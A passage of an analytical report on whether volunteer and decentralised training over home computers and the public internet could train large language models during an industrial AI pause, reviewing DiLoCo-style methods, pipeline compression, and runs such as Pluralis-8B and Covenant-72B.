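With H = 500, the nodes communicate 500 times less than in ordinary data parallelism. The copies drift apart during the local steps, so the method is no longer equivalent to training on one big machine and could have produced a much worse model. In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model of 150 million parameters. The researchers measured its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts unseen text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, against 15.30 for data parallelism with the same amount of computing. A single worker that performed all the updates one after another reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. The researchers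 plotted perplexity against training steps and treated the communication time as negligible, so these results show that the model learns well with rare exchanges but are weak evidence of training speed on a real home connection.

Longer gaps between exchanges cost surprisingly little. Going from 50 local steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by 2.9 per cent while cutting communication twentyfold.

For DeepSeek-V3, 500 local steps would cut the sending time from 5,300 years to a little under 11. If the nodes also sent each number in 4 bits instead of 32, sending would take about 16 months, which would fit inside a two-year pause. But the 500-step result comes from a model more than 4,000 times smaller, and the calculation assumes that every household can store all 671 billion parameters.

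The 4-bit numbers come from *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025). In the original DiLoCo, nodes communicated rarely, but each time they all had to stop training and send the whole model at once. The 2025 version divides the model into fragments of a few layers and exchanges one fragment at a time, which lowers the peak load on the connection. Nodes keep training while a fragment is in transit. They also compress each number they send to 4 bits, with no visible loss of quality.

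They tested this with two nodes and models of 35 million to 4 billion parameters, and simulated the speed of the link. In the longest test, they trained a model of 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. Its final evaluation loss (the average error in predicting unseen text) was 2.45, the same as under data parallelism, though the nodes exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. On a simulated connection of 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), training would take 8.75 hours with the new method and 1,097 hours with data parallelism. With an infinitely fast connection, both would take 6.75 hours, so the slow link made training with the new method about 30 per cent longer.

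A gigabit per second is still a fast connection for a home, especially for uploads. In the simulation, keeping the chips busy 95 per cent of the time required 1 to 5 Gbit/s for models of 1 to 100 billion parameters. That is 17 to 80 times the household upload speed in Epoch AI's example. Researchers designed these methods mainly to link data centres, and the published savings are relative to the hundreds of gigabits per second that ordinary training would need.

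The improvements also depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports an attempt to overlap training and sending without dividing the model into fragments. At 1.5 billion parameters, training became unstable and broke down after about 900 steps, or about 500 with the settings recommended in the 2025 paper. The overlap also saved almost no time on slow connections, because it can safely last only about five training steps and sending the data takes far longer. Anyone who builds a training system for home computers from published methods should therefore expect to lose some of the reported gains if they combine the methods differently.

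Nodes can also save bandwidth by sending only some of the numbers. In their 2025 experiments, Douillard and colleagues found that this harmed the model much more than lowering the precision did, especially when the nodes chose at random which numbers to drop. Other methods reduce the harm through error feedback, in which each node stores whatever it did not send and adds it to the next message. Epoch AI describes several methods that use error feedback or something similar, including DeMo, which sends large changes first and lets small ones accumulate, and SparseLoCo, the method used in the Covenant-72B public training run.

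### The cost of adding nodes

Volunteers' computers are slow, so a large run would need very many of them. The 2023 experiments gave reason to doubt that adding more computers would be enough. Douillard and colleagues varied the number of workers while giving each the same number of steps. Going from one worker to eight improved perplexity from 16.23 to 15.02. Going from eight to 64 used eight times as much computing but improved it only to 14.96.

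The best measurements come from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They held the amount of training text fixed and compared data parallelism with DiLoCo on one, two, four and eight nodes, for models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. With eight nodes, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9 per cent higher than data parallelism's for the smallest model and 1.1 per cent higher for the largest. They then trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters on up to four nodes. With two nodes, DiLoCo slightly outperformed data parallelism. With four, its loss was about 0.3 per cent higher at 10 billion parameters, much the same as at 2.4 billion, so the penalty may not keep shrinking as models grow. They measured model quality in these runs and calculated the effect of slow networks separately.

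Differences of 1 per cent sound trivial, but loss falls so slowly with additional computing that closing even a small gap is expensive. Epoch AI estimated from these results that going from one node to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing, so that the eight nodes need about 1.5 times as many operations to reach the same quality. If every further eightfold increase cost the same again, the penalty for M nodes would be

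1.5^(log₈ M)

For 10,000 nodes, log₈ M is about 4.4 and the penalty is about 6. This penalty is extrapolated from eight nodes, and Epoch AI itself calls the extrapolation naive.

A different reading of the same data gives a higher figure. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on M nodes:

L ≈ 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

To cancel the effect of the extra nodes, N must grow in proportion to M^0.118. In these experiments the amount of text grew in proportion to N, so computing grew with the square of N and the penalty is roughly M^0.24. The penalty is 1.6 for eight nodes, close to Epoch AI's estimate, but nearly 9 for 10,000. The gap between 6 and 9 comes from a tiny difference in the starting point, so neither number is very reliable.

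At the average speed estimated earlier, 10,000 gaming cards have the combined peak speed of 350 H100s. Even the lower figure, a sixfold loss, would reduce that to the equivalent of fewer than 60, before counting any time spent waiting for data. A run of 10^26 FLOP within a year would need about 3,200 H100s.

Training thousands of copies would probably also be difficult because the nodes divide each batch among themselves. If 10,000 nodes shared DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens, each would get 6,300, or one or two long passages of text. Each node would then train for hundreds of steps on very noisy gradient estimates. Larger batches would help, and DiLoCo tolerates them better than data parallelism does, but they mean fewer updates from the same amount of text.

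Home computers also differ in speed and go offline without warning. In the earlier forms of DiLoCo, the other nodes had to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, removes most of that waiting. Groups of chips train independently and send updates to a central synchroniser, which combines whichever updates have arrived and gives more weight to those from groups that processed more text. The researchers simulated failures in a system of 2.4 million chips, each of which failed once a year on average. The chips spent 40 per cent of their time on useful work when treated as a single group, and 86 per cent when divided into 16 groups.

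One failure a year is very low for household computers. If owners switch their computers off once a day, about 6,600 of them cause as many interruptions as those 2.4 million chips. A central synchroniser would also be an obvious target for a government to shut down during a pause, though a group could host one in secret or move it.

### Splitting the model across small cards

Everything so far assumes that each node can hold the whole model. Training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so the 24 gigabytes of an RTX 4090 can hold 1.5 billion parameters, and the 12 gigabytes of an RTX 3060 half that, before counting intermediate results. DeepSeek-V3 would need almost 11 terabytes, the memory of about 450 RTX 4090s. DiLoCo needs two-thirds more memory than ordinary training because each node also stores the last shared copy of the model and a record of earlier updates. The streaming version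 can keep most of this extra data in the computer's main memory, but the model still has to fit on the card. In DiLoCo experiments on larger models, a "node" is therefore a cluster of data-centre chips.

Gaming cards can take part in training a large model only if each holds a piece of it. In pipeline parallelism, the first node holds the first few layers, the second node the next few, and so on. A passage of text goes through the nodes in order, and the corrections come back in reverse order. The nodes pass activations, the intermediate results for each token, forward and the gradients of those activations back. This data is much smaller than the whole model, but the nodes must send it for every passage. They can't postpone sending it for 500 steps, because the next node has nothing to work on until it arrives.

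Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give the figures for a model of 8.6 billion parameters built by their company, Pluralis. It represents each token by 5,120 numbers and reads passages of 4,096 tokens, so the activations that cross from one node to the next take up

4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits ≈ 671 Mbit

Sending the uncompressed data takes 3.4 seconds at 200 Mbit/s and more than 11 seconds at 60 Mbit/s. In the public training run of this model, contributors' cards typically needed 0.28 seconds to process a passage, so at 200 Mbit/s a card would be working for about a twelfth of the time. Compressing the data a hundredfold cuts the transfer to 0.03 seconds at 200 Mbit/s and 0.11 seconds at 60 Mbit/s.

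Compressing activations is harder than compressing gradients. In *Does compressing activations help model parallel training?*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2023) tried three families of compression methods in more than 160 settings and concluded that splitting a model behaves fundamentally differently from copying it. Errors in one node's activations pass through every later layer and accumulate.

The hundredfold compression avoids this by changing the model. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) restrict every layer to writing to the same small set of directions, so the total also lies within those directions and a node can describe it with far fewer numbers. In the Pluralis model, about 51 numbers per token replace 5,120. The receiving node reconstructs the full activations exactly from these numbers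 and some fixed information that both nodes already have. Ramasinghe and colleagues report that models of around a billion parameters, trained this way on low-end GPUs with 80 Mbit/s connections, learn as well as models trained with 100 Gbit/s connections.

The restriction leaves the Pluralis model with 8.6 billion trainable parameters, where an unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion. The developers found that this did not slow learning in their smaller experiments. Whether it would hold back a model a hundred times larger is an open question, which matters because pipelines over home connections hardly work without the compression.

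Pipelines also need some data parallelism. A pool with thousands of cards has many copies of each group of layers, and these copies have to stay similar. One layer of the Pluralis model has about 310 million parameters, or 10 gigabits, so exchanging it in full would take almost a minute at 200 Mbit/s. Avraham and colleagues instead had the copies average 5 per cent of their parameters every 20 steps, in the background, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps. In tests with models of about 1 billion parameters, training still worked when cards differed in speed by a factor of ten. Training got worse when fewer than about 85 per cent of the nodes completed the averaging, and recovered after the failing nodes were removed.

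Splitting the model should also reduce the penalty for adding nodes. If 10,000 cards form pipelines of 100, there are 100 copies of each layer, and Epoch AI's rule gives a penalty of about 2.5 instead of 6. But the rule comes from a different method of averaging, and Pluralis left the slowest part of its pipeline at just 16 copies during its public run, because more copies might have drifted apart and slowed the learning.

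To find out how slow a connection could be, Avraham and colleagues simulated one group of layers with 20 nodes, four with fast connections and 16 with restricted ones. They replaced the real layers with simple calculations on ordinary processors, but the nodes exchanged as much data as the 8.6-billion-parameter model would require. At 200 Mbit/s, fewer than 15 per cent of the averaging rounds were incomplete, and nearly all the parameters still got through. Failures were more common at 50 and 100 Mbit/s. They also calculated that a contributor might have to send and receive between 113 and 186 Mbit/s.

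Pluralis therefore admitted only contributors with at least 200 Mbit/s of download bandwidth and a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. They also needed a card with 24 gigabytes of memory and a computer with 80 gigabytes of main memory to hold the running information that does not fit on the card. The RTX 3060 and 4060, two of the most common gaming cards, have 12 gigabytes or less, and few gaming PCs have close to 80 gigabytes of main memory. These rules exclude most of the 240 million gaming cards in the earlier estimate from the best-tested system of this kind. However, they applied to one run, and a different design could accept smaller cards by giving each fewer layers.

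Mixture-of-experts models can also save memory. They contain many sub-networks ("experts") but use only a few for each token, and nodes can hold different experts. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports training models of 2 and 7 billion parameters from scratch with a memory-saving decentralised method. For the last 30 per cent of the text, the researchers halved each node's batch and had the nodes exchange updates more often, every 50 steps, to make the model learn faster. This suggests that infrequent exchanges had begun to slow its learning.

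### Why slow links hurt larger models less

In one important respect, slow connections become less of an obstacle to pipeline training as models grow, contrary to what Erdil expected in his interview with Transformer. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, based a training system on this observation, known as the square-cube law. They used the system to train a model with 1 billion shared parameters, equivalent to about 13 billion without sharing, on modest T4 data-centre cards with connections below 200 Mbit/s.

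As a model gets wider, its computation grows faster than the traffic between nodes. The width, d, is how many numbers represent each token. A node sends d numbers per token to the next node, so doubling the width doubles the traffic. But a layer has about 12 × d² parameters and uses each of them for every token, so doubling the width quadruples the computation. Each card then does twice as much computation for every bit it receives and spends less of its time waiting. The fixed delay of each trip across the internet also becomes a smaller part of the total time.

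But wider layers need more memory. The table applies the formula to three widths, with one layer per card, passages of 4,096 tokens and 16 bytes per parameter. Meta's Llama 3 405B uses the last width.

| Width | Uncompressed activations | Work per bit sent | Memory for one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,120 | 671 Mbit | 1 | 5 GB |
| 10,240 | 1,342 Mbit | 2 | 20 GB |
| 16,384 | 2,147 Mbit | 3.2 | 52 GB |

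At the width of the largest Llama model, a single layer no longer fits on any gaming card unless the computer moves most of the data to main memory. At smaller widths, a card that could hold four layers of one model can hold only one layer of a model twice as wide. It then does the same work for each token but has to send twice as much data, so it waits longer than it did with the narrower model. The pipeline also gets longer, and Avraham and colleagues point out that each additional group of layers adds another trip across the internet for every passage. A run can hide these delays by keeping more passages in progress at once, but then the nodes have more to coordinate. The law therefore favours larger models only as long as each card can hold as many layers as before, so the cards' memory limits how much a pool can benefit from it.

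For data parallelism, larger models benefit for a different reason. Charles and colleagues simulated how fast a connection nodes would need in order to spend at least half their time computing, if they exchanged updates every 300 steps. A model of 10 billion parameters needed 0.5 Gbit/s, and one of 405 billion needed 0.7 Gbit/s. The larger model has 40 times as much to send, but each of its training steps takes about 30 times as long, which leaves more time for sending. DeepSeek-V3 needed 1.7 Gbit/s because it is a mixture-of-experts model. The nodes must exchange all 671 billion parameters, though each token uses only a small part of them. The three figures are between 8 and 28 times an upload speed of 60 Mbit/s.

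### Phones and laptops

Phones run into the memory limit much sooner. Each has room for about 32 million parameters, so ten of them would have to share a single layer of the Pluralis model. That requires tensor parallelism, in which several devices share each multiplication within a layer and have to exchange the results. Data centres keep this traffic on their fastest links, usually between chips in the same machine. Ten phones on one desk might manage it, but if they were in different cities they would spend nearly all their time waiting for each other's results.

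Small devices have another weakness when they train language models on their main processor instead of a GPU. According to *Xronos* (2026), calculation and communication compete for that processor, so the usual remedy for slow links, computing while data is in transit, works less well than on a gaming PC. *Xronos* presents a system for fine-tuning (adjusting an existing model to a new task) on groups of such devices. The paper found that tensor parallelism suited them better than pipelines, but existing versions performed poorly when the devices differed in speed, so the system uses a new one.

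Laptops have more memory, and ten gigabytes would hold two layers of the Pluralis model. A gaming laptop also has a GPU to do the calculations while the main processor handles the network. On an office laptop, the two tasks compete for the main processor, as they do on the devices in *Xronos*.

### Measured losses

| Experiment | Model | Nodes | Slow network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues, 2023 | 150 million parameters | 8 | Assumed | Perplexity 15.02, against 15.30 for data parallelism with equal computing |
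| Douillard and colleagues, 2023 | 150 million | 64 | Assumed | Perplexity 14.96, with eight times the computing of the 8-node test |
| Douillard and colleagues, 2025 | 1 billion | 2 | Simulated, 1 Gbit/s | Same loss as data parallelism; about 30% more time than with unlimited bandwidth |
| Charles and colleagues, 2025 | 2.4 billion | 8 | Simulated separately | Loss 1.1% higher than data parallelism |
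| Charles and colleagues, 2025 | 10 billion | 4 | Simulated separately | Loss about 0.3% higher |
| *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 2026 | None (simulation of failures) | 16 groups, 2.4 million simulated chips | Chip failures simulated | 14% of computing time lost, against 60% in a single group |
| Avraham and colleagues, 2026 | Stand-in for 8.6 billion | 20 | Simulated, 200 Mbit/s | Fewer than 15% of averaging rounds incomplete |

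## Training runs that pooled computers over the public internet

Since 2024, several companies have trained language models over the public internet on machines that outsiders supplied. These runs had to cope with real internet connections and with contributors joining and leaving, but their hardware differed greatly. Some used graphics cards that an individual could buy. The largest run required every contributor to provide a server full of data-centre chips, which an industrial pause would shut down.

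People often count consumer and data-center hardware together. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), for example, describes a model called Covenant-72B as the work of "more than 70 independent miners". Miners are participants in Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that pays people for AI work. The number is correct, but each miner needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and a machine with eight rents for about $50 an hour.

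### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis-8B is the closest thing so far to the critics' scenario. Pluralis trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of educational web text over 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Avraham and colleagues describe the run in detail. Pluralis used only its own machines for the first 5,000 of the 60,000 training steps, then opened the run to anyone who met its hardware and connection requirements. Outsiders contributed 330 machines.

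Pluralis admitted at most 60 machines at a time. The pool filled within two days and stayed full for five weeks, even as machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. On average, a machine stayed for about three days. Around step 40,000 a large group left at once and the model briefly got worse, but it recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention.

The pool processed about 170,000 tokens per second. By the usual rule of thumb, that is

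6 × 8.6 billion × 170,000 ≈ 8.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the whole pool was about as fast as 22 H100s, which would fit in three standard eight-chip servers. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 360 years.

Avraham and colleagues measured the pool's efficiency by dividing the tokens it processed per second by the combined peak speed of all its cards. The result was 63 per cent of the figure for a similar model trained on an H100 cluster, but this average includes Pluralis's own well-connected machines. In the parts of the pipeline where outsiders worked, the cards did useful arithmetic at about 20 per cent of their peak speed, compared with 36 to 39 per cent where Pluralis worked alone. Some of the gap was deliberate, because Pluralis kept more machines than it needed in the parts with outsiders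 so that departures would not slow the run.

To see whether the unreliable network had harmed the model, the researchers trained a reference copy on a dedicated cluster for 27,000 steps, and its loss was slightly lower. The reference used the same compressed design and sparse averaging, so the comparison does not measure how much those changes harmed performance relative to an ordinary model. Pluralis also stopped training early. It had planned to shrink the training adjustments gradually over 154,900 steps, or about 1.3 trillion tokens.

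### How much of the work outsiders did

Pluralis split the model into seven stages and ran the first and last entirely on its own machines. It also supplied 4 of the roughly 16 machines in each of the five middle stages. Avraham and colleagues report each stage's peak speed and utilisation, which allow a rough estimate of Pluralis's share of the work. The first and last stages had 30 per cent of the pool's peak speed but did about 44 per cent of the useful arithmetic.

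The work in the middle stages is harder to divide between Pluralis and outside contributors. If all 16 machines in a stage did equal work, Pluralis did a quarter of that stage's work and 58 per cent of the total. But contributors averaged only about 80 batches a minute each, most of them a single passage of text, while each stage handled about 2,500 passages a minute. At that rate, 12 contributors would have done around 40 per cent of their stage's work, and Pluralis nearly 80 per cent of the total. The contributors' average includes hours when new machines were still catching up, so Pluralis's true share probably lies between these two estimates. Contributors therefore did the work of perhaps five to nine H100s.

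They depended on Pluralis in other ways too. Only Pluralis's machines calculated the averages that kept the copies of each stage similar, and a single Pluralis server controlled who could join. The company's eventual goal is a network with no central coordinator, but Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

The contributed machines were not typical home computers either. Fifty-five per cent had RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards. The others had professional workstation cards or the L40S, a data-centre card that Pluralis allowed because it is equivalent to one of those workstation cards. By late June, about 40 per cent of the connected machines had gaming cards and 35 per cent had the L40S, whose share had risen. Half of all the contributed machines had at least 504 gigabytes of main memory, many times what a gaming PC has.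 Many contributors were probably using servers, perhaps rented ones, so Avraham and colleagues' phrase "predominantly consumer GPUs" overstates the role of people's homes.

The distance between machines seems to have mattered more than bandwidth. Contributors with the shortest delays processed 98 batches a minute and those with the longest processed 58, while bandwidth above the 200 Mbit/s minimum made no difference. The effect of delay alone is uncertain because more than half of the machines with the shortest delays had L40S cards, the most productive type in the run.

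### Tests with uneven machines and failed averaging

In Pluralis's smaller tests, training coped with a tenfold difference in speed, but all the machines had the same L40S card. Pluralis imitated mixed hardware by restricting some machines' connections. The tests are good evidence about unequal speeds, but they do not cover other difficulties of a mixed pool, such as cards with different amounts of memory.

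They then added 36 machines with a delay of 80 milliseconds, the most the public run allowed. Some averaging rounds took more than four and a half minutes. Seven of the 36 failed so often that they shut themselves down, and learning was slower until they did.

The 85 per cent threshold for successful averaging comes from another test, in which the researchers deliberately made machines fail, at first in one round out of five and later in every round. At worst, learning almost stalled for about 3,000 steps. Pluralis therefore programmed every machine in the public run to quit after failing two rounds out of three.

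That rule protects a pool from bad equipment but not from sabotage, since a saboteur could alter the program to ignore it. Pluralis relied on its admission server to guard against saboteurs. The server checked that each machine ran unmodified software and could refuse to renew its credentials. A pool without such a server would need another defence. Public pools already face this danger. Cruz recalls in *Orion-100B* that a training network the company Macrocosmos opened to the public in June 2025 collapsed almost immediately from overload and deliberate attacks.

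### Runs on data-centre chips

The other well-known runs used data parallelism, which requires too much memory per node for home computers to train models of this size. Each node needs about 160 gigabytes for a model of 10 billion parameters and 640 gigabytes for one of 40 billion, which is the combined memory of eight large data-centre chips.

Prime Intellect, a company that builds software for decentralised training, trained INTELLECT-1 in late 2024. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Prime Intellect chose the participants, who supplied up to 14 servers with eight H100s each. The servers alternated between training independently for about 38 minutes and exchanging updates for 8 minutes, so they were computing for 82 per cent of the time. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much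 smaller model that Alibaba had trained with a similar amount of computing.

The company Nous Research also selected the participants for its 40-billion-parameter model, Consilience. A version trained on 1.2 trillion tokens had used about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly five times as much as INTELLECT-1. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a competing company, contains the best-known comparison of the two models. It reports their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing scores 25 per cent. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 per cent and Consilience 24.2 per cent. Consilience also scored lower on the other six tests, although it had used far more computing. It was still being trained, so its scores are a poor guide to how the finished model might perform.

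Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI announced in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

The run used about eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, or one two-hundredth of 10^26, to train a model seven times the size. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. At least 70 participants joined at some point, but on average only 17 contributed to each update. An automatic checker tested whether each participant's update improved the model and rejected those that looked useless or copied. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates in only 70 seconds, at speeds of no more than 110 Mbit/s up and 500 Mbit/s down. They were therefore computing for about 94 per cent of the time.

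A good home internet connection can reach those speeds, so the run is strong evidence that bandwidth need not prevent the training of a large model. Memory is still an obstacle, because the method that saved so much bandwidth works only if each participant can hold all 72 billion parameters. A gaming card with twenty-odd gigabytes of memory cannot replace a server with more than a thousand.

The reported batch sizes and timings imply that the network processed about 157,000 tokens per second, nearly the same as Pluralis-8B but with a model more than eight times as large. That is 6.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, equivalent to about 170 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. At that speed, the full run would have taken about 80 days. While training was under way, Epoch AI gave the network's effective speed as 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is 13 times higher and hard to reconcile with the settings that Lidin and colleagues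 later published.

On MMLU, Covenant-72B scored 67.1, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored slightly lower on some other tests. These scores do not isolate the effect of training over the internet, because the two teams used different data and Covenant AI ended training on selected material, including instructions, code and mathematics. Better models were already available for anyone to download when Covenant-72B appeared. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, wrote that people would have been pleased with it in 2023 or 2024, but that it was "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

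About 17 servers contributed at any one time, which at $50 an hour each would have cost about $1.6 million over 80 days. Covenant AI still needed data centres, though it did not need one large cluster or a fixed list of partners.

### Attempts since Covenant-72B

Neither of two later projects pooled more computing in a single run, although both sound comparable or larger. Macrocosmos trained a 100-billion-parameter model, Orion-100B, across 48 separate A100 chips. As in the Pluralis system, each chip held only part of the model, so no participant needed a large server. But all 48 chips were in five American data centres, and the company stopped after two days because of the cost. The model had trained on only 1.1 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's. Cruz calls the run a test of whether the system works, and lists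 mixed hardware, untrusted participants and consumer cards as later steps. Macrocosmos also runs a public network for home machines, but Cruz says it needs more work before it can train large models at an acceptable speed.

The Bittensor group that had produced Covenant-72B was planning a trillion-parameter model in April 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz. The model that the same part of the network produced that summer had 10 billion parameters. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a competition that ran from 2 June to 10 August, in which miners separately trained improved versions of the current best model. A new version replaced the old one only if it predicted text measurably better, which happened 203 times in 2,163 contests. This design avoids most of the communication problem because competitors need to share only finished models. But it loses the main benefit of pooling, since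 most of the work goes into versions that nobody uses and each competitor can improve the model only as fast as its own hardware allows.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Machines | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 servers with 8 H100s each | Selected participants |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion (unfinished) | 2.9 × 10^23 | Each held the full model | Selected participants |
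| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 servers at a time, with at least 8 B200s each | Anyone with such a server |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | Up to about 60 contributed single-card machines at a time, plus 44 of Pluralis's own | Anyone who met the minimum requirements |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 single A100s in data centres | Macrocosmos only |

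### How many people would take part

The record for volunteer computing is far above the speed of any of these runs. Folding@home, a protein-research project, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about 275 times the speed of Pluralis-8B and, according to Epoch AI, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. This was in the spring of 2020, when the project turned to the proteins of the new coronavirus. People were stuck at home and wanted to help against the pandemic, and they could do so by installing a free program and leaving it to run.

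The record is impressive as a feat of recruitment but small beside the hardware in people's homes. It equals about 2,400 H100s at full speed, or 0.03 per cent of the estimated raw stock of today's gaming cards. A pool would need about 170 times as much computing power to exceed what a 99 per cent cut would leave running. Folding@home could also use almost any machine at any time, whereas most of those machines would fail Pluralis's entry requirements.

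Training runs have attracted far fewer people. The Pluralis run with the most devices was an earlier one that trained a model of 7.5 billion parameters. Pluralis reports that it used more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs around the world. For Pluralis-8B, requests to join came from 612 different internet addresses, and 404 of those never got in, mostly because the run was full. The cap makes it impossible to say how many people would have joined a larger run, but 612 is a modest number for a widely advertised public experiment.

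Participants also had different reasons for joining. Bittensor paid its miners in cryptocurrency, which explains why people would rent $50-an-hour servers to train someone else's model. Even so, participation in Covenant-72B was lower than its developers had expected, and they had to extend their training schedule. Pluralis offered contributors a public ranking and the prospect of models they would own together. Its researchers thank 176 operators for seeing the importance of the effort.

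A pause could weaken or strengthen these motives. Volunteers who lent a computer to fight a pandemic might not lend it to a project their government had just declared dangerous. But some people would see an illegal run as a defence of open technology, and a model nobody else was allowed to build could be worth a great deal. No one has yet had to recruit contributors under those conditions.

### Training in secret

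Every run described here took place openly, when training was legal and data centres were available. An industrial pause would have removed every server behind Covenant-72B, as well as Pluralis's own machines, which did more than half of its pool's work. It would also have given the police a reason to look for the remaining machines. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through storage at Cloudflare, a large American internet company, which could have closed the accounts. Pluralis used commercial cloud storage for the files that new machines needed, and published the number and geographic distribution of participating machines on a website.

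Future pools could be larger than these. Young companies with limited budgets organised these pools while competing with far richer laboratories for engineers and chips. During a pause, those laboratories would have thousands of experts with little to do, some of whom might help an illegal project. Organisers could also replace the cloud services with storage on their own machines, though this would be somewhat slower and less reliable.

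A pool that recruited openly would be harder to hide. Pluralis's machines found one another through a shared directory in which each was listed as online, and they had to accept connections from strangers. The company's monitoring program joined through the ordinary admission process and used the directory to see which machines were present. An investigator admitted to an illegal pool could do the same and collect the other machines' internet addresses. Participants could route their traffic through intermediaries to hide their locations, but that would add to the delays that probably already slowed Pluralis's contributors. A pool could instead admit only people its organisers trusted, but it would then have far fewer cards.

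## Estimates of how large a pooled training run could become

No one has tried to pool computers on the scale that would worry a government during a pause, so any estimate of what such a pool could achieve is a projection. In the most detailed published projection, from December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than was used to train the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in pooled runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used in the leading laboratories' largest runs grew about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four every year and close in about five and a half years.

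Epoch AI did not expect the trends to continue that long, but it did not think slow connections would end them. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, had used only two basic methods of saving bandwidth. Sending 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, and only a quarter of them, would allow a model eight times larger over the same connections. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model, so training it would take 64 times the compute. Sending updates while the chips keep working could double the model's size again, which would quadruple the compute. Together these steps would raise the compute from 6 × 10^22 to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Nobody has tested the whole combination at that size, and it assumes each node has enough memory for the entire model, which home computers don't.

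Epoch AI was less sure that the organisers of these runs could get enough computers, and thought they were unlikely to reach frontier amounts of compute this decade.

A separate analysis by Epoch AI describes a decentralised run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. The run would use 23 purpose-built data centres, connected by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre with about 100 million times the bandwidth of a household upload. An industrial pause would switch off all of those sites, so the figure does not indicate what people could do from home.

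### Folding@home and Bitcoin as precedents

Epoch AI based its estimate of how much further pooled runs could grow on two networks that had already recruited hardware on a large scale, Folding@home and Bitcoin. Folding@home's peak of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, sustained for 100 days, would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the training compute of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus. Bitcoin miners have built infrastructure worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for roughly one gigawatt-scale AI data centre, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that pooled networks could become 30 to 3,000 times faster and, with longer runs, train models with 50 to 5,000 times more compute.

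The lower figure is a reasonable but generous estimate of what volunteers might do. It assumes that a project could sustain for more than three months a speed reached only briefly in the first months of a pandemic. It also doesn't account for the time that cards training a single model spend waiting for one another, which Folding@home's independent jobs avoided.

The Bitcoin figure is a comparison of spending, and most of that money went into machines that cannot train AI models. Epoch AI took a mining company's estimate that each exahash per second of capacity (10^18 of Bitcoin's calculations every second) costs $30 million to build, and multiplied it by the network's 943 exahashes per second. By the company's assumptions, about $19 million of the $30 million goes to mining chips and $11 million to the site and its power supply. The sites cost $750,000 per megawatt, compared with about $12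 million per megawatt for an AI data centre, excluding chips.

Bitcoin shows that a network with no owner can attract tens of billions of dollars of investment if it pays people to take part. Without a pause, a training network might do the same, and its members could spend the money on AI chips. During a pause, they could not legally run those chips, and a gigawatt site would be about the easiest kind for inspectors to find. Folding@home is therefore the relevant precedent, which points to the lower end of Epoch AI's range.

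Epoch AI says this room for expansion would let the current growth last three to six years. However, a pool growing 20-fold a year would grow fiftyfold in 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8. The three-to-six-year estimate fits growth of about fourfold a year, the rate at which the pools were gaining on the frontier. A pool growing 20-fold a year could therefore reach Folding@home's scale well within a two-year pause, and would then need a new source of computers to keep growing.

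### Catching up with a frontier that has stopped

The five and a half years assume that the laboratories keep moving. The time needed to close a gap is

years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth of pools ÷ yearly growth of the frontier)

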